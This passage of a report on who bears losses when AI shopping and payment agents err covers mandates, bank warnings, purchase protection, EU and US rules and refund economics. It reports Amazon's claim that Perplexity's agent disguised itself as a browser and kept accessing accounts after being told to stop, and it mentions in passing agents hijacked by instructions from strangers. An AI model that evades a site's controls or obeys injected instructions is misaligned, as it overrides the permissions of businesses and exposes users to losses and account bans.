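Google's payment mandates provide some of this evidence, but Luitel points out that they don't specify who bears a loss or how long each company has to keep its records. A mandate also can't settle a dispute about details it leaves out. If the user signed "a flight for the wedding, under $1,000", the agent could book the wrong week, and a perfect record would still show that it had complied with the mandate.

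GLEIF (2026), a foundation that oversees identity codes for companies, argues that existing law can already assign liability but that practical proof of delegated authority is missing. GLEIF has an interest in promoting better identification, but it is largely right about the shirt example. In the hijacked ticket example, however, the parties could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the payment was unauthorised.

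Missing evidence shouldn't automatically count against the customer. In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. Under EU law, a record that someone used a card is not necessarily enough to prove authorisation. But a US bank may need to prove only that the customer gave the agent access.

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would require many agents that act for users to keep real-time records. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require one chain of evidence linking the companies. The US standards agency, NIST, has begun work on how agents prove their authority, but its initial effort covers agents inside organisations and leaves consumer agents for later.

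### The warning from six banks

On 22 September 2026, a group of banks warned that shopping agents could increase fraud, scams and privacy breaches. Ofonagoro (2026) counts six banks in the group in *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*. A Chinese report based on Reuters' coverage, 金融界's *美银等多家银行警告* (2026), names NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One and New Zealand's ASB.

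The banks found that customers were keen to use shopping agents but unsure whether an agent would act in their interests, whether they would be protected if it bought the wrong thing, and whom to ask for help. They worried that an agent might ask for card details and type them straight into a shop's website, or steer the customer to a payment method with weaker protection. They want businesses to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction. They also want clearer explanations of agents' decisions and safeguards for customer data.

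Banks earn money from card payments, so they have a commercial reason to warn people about the alternatives. Payment tokens already address part of their concern about card details. Protection really was uncertain, but within weeks banks including Bank of America were telling customers that they were responsible for their agents.

### What purchase protection covers

Private cover fills some of the gaps. Meta lists four benefits for eligible purchases that Muse makes through Link: cover for damaged or lost items, refunds after price drops, free returns, and a return guarantee. If Muse orders shoes in the wrong size, the returns benefits may help, just as they would if the customer had made the mistake. None of the benefits is designed for a valid ticket for the wrong date, money sent to a fraudster by bank transfer, or a leaked address.

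Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* describes something closer to insurance for agents: the company's Agent Purchase Protection, which extends safeguards to transactions that agents carry out. Before relying on it, a user should check whether it covers losses from an agent's misunderstanding or only from fraud, and whether the agent must be one the company recognises. A home-built agent with a card number stored in a file is the least likely to qualify.

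### Rules for the companies that build and use agents

Payment law deals with losses after they happen. Other rules are meant to prevent them, though few were written for personal shopping agents. Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI is among the most specific. Organisations that follow it limit an agent's access and autonomy in advance, keep people accountable, add technical controls and tell users about their own responsibilities. The framework is voluntary and carries no penalties of its own.

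The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to collect no more personal data than it needs, protect that data, and normally report a serious breach to the regulator within 72 hours. People can claim compensation for harm caused by a violation, which is the nearest equivalent to a refund for a leak, but they have to prove the harm. The regulation exempts someone who uses an agent for purely private purposes, but it still applies to the company running the agent and to a shop owner whose agent reads customers' emails and issues refunds.

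The EU AI Act is less relevant to household errands. Its strictest requirements apply to listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and buying a plane ticket isn't on the list. The Act also generally requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, which matters when an agent writes to a stranger. The EU's new Product Liability Directive may be more useful to individuals. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and covers the destruction of personal data, so it could help someone whose defective agent deletes their family photos. It doesn't cover purely financial losses such as the $900.

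In the US, most lawmaking on AI is happening in the states. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system acted autonomously. This covers users as well as companies, so someone whose agent harms a third party can't use that defense. PYMNTS's *States Move to Rein in Rogue AI as Federal Guardrails Lag* (2026) reports that California is also considering independent audits and shutdown mechanisms for advanced models in general, not for shopping errands.

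### Businesses that bar agents

A user's permission may not be enough for an agent to use a website. JPMorgan Chase requires agents to identify themselves at all times and to answer truthfully when asked whether they are human, and it reserves the right to block any agent. Resy, a restaurant-booking service, bars agents, so an agent can break a site's rules just by reserving a table, even though the reservation is free and easy to cancel.

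The main legal test is the lawsuit Amazon filed in November 2025 against Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser and continuing after Amazon told it to stop. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer should have the same access as the customer.

In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Maxine Chesney, granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's agent had entered Amazon customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court paused the order later that month while it considered Perplexity's challenge. Neither decision was a final judgment. If Chesney's reasoning prevails, an agent will need permission from both the customer and the site, and a business will be able to exclude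 even a careful agent.

Bans also create a risk for users that has little to do with the quality of the agent. A business might cancel an order or close the account, and a customer could lose access to years of purchases because an agent bought a $15 phone case.

### How a refund changes the verdict on a task

A task is safer for the user if someone else covers the loss. But the law mainly requires refunds for fraud, and mistakes may cost users more. In the earlier example of a $5,000 transfer to a builder, the expected loss was $25.50, of which $25 came from errors and 50 cents from attacks. If the bank refunded all losses from attacks but none from errors, the user's expected loss would still be $25, far more than the $2 worth of time saved.

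If the bank refunded errors too, the user would gain $2 from each unguarded transfer and the bank would lose $25.50, so together they would be $23.50 worse off. The bank would recover its losses through fees, which customers who never use an agent would also pay. Full refunds could also lead people to read approval requests less carefully.

Refunds are useful when a loss is rare but ruinous. If one user in 10,000 loses $5,000, an insurer could refund every loss by charging each user a little over 50 cents, and a user with $6,000 in savings would no longer risk losing most of it. The number of losses would stay the same unless the insurer also required a guardrail, such as a spending cap.

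The best argument for making companies pay is that they can prevent losses more cheaply than their customers can. An AI company can improve an approval request for millions of people at once, and a bank can let customers limit an agent to moving money between their own accounts. Neither has much reason to make these changes while customers bear the cost. A sensible rule would make the AI company pay when its agent exceeds a clear instruction or follows an instruction from a stranger, and make the user pay for a purchase they approved after seeing accurate details. Under that rule, the company would owe the $900 if the agent misread 12 June, and the user would owe it if they approved a request that plainly showed 19 June.

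Liability rules don't change the assessment of tasks that could expose private information, because a refund can't undo a leak. The leak may also affect someone other than the user, such as a friend whose news was in the user's inbox, and that person has no card charge to dispute.
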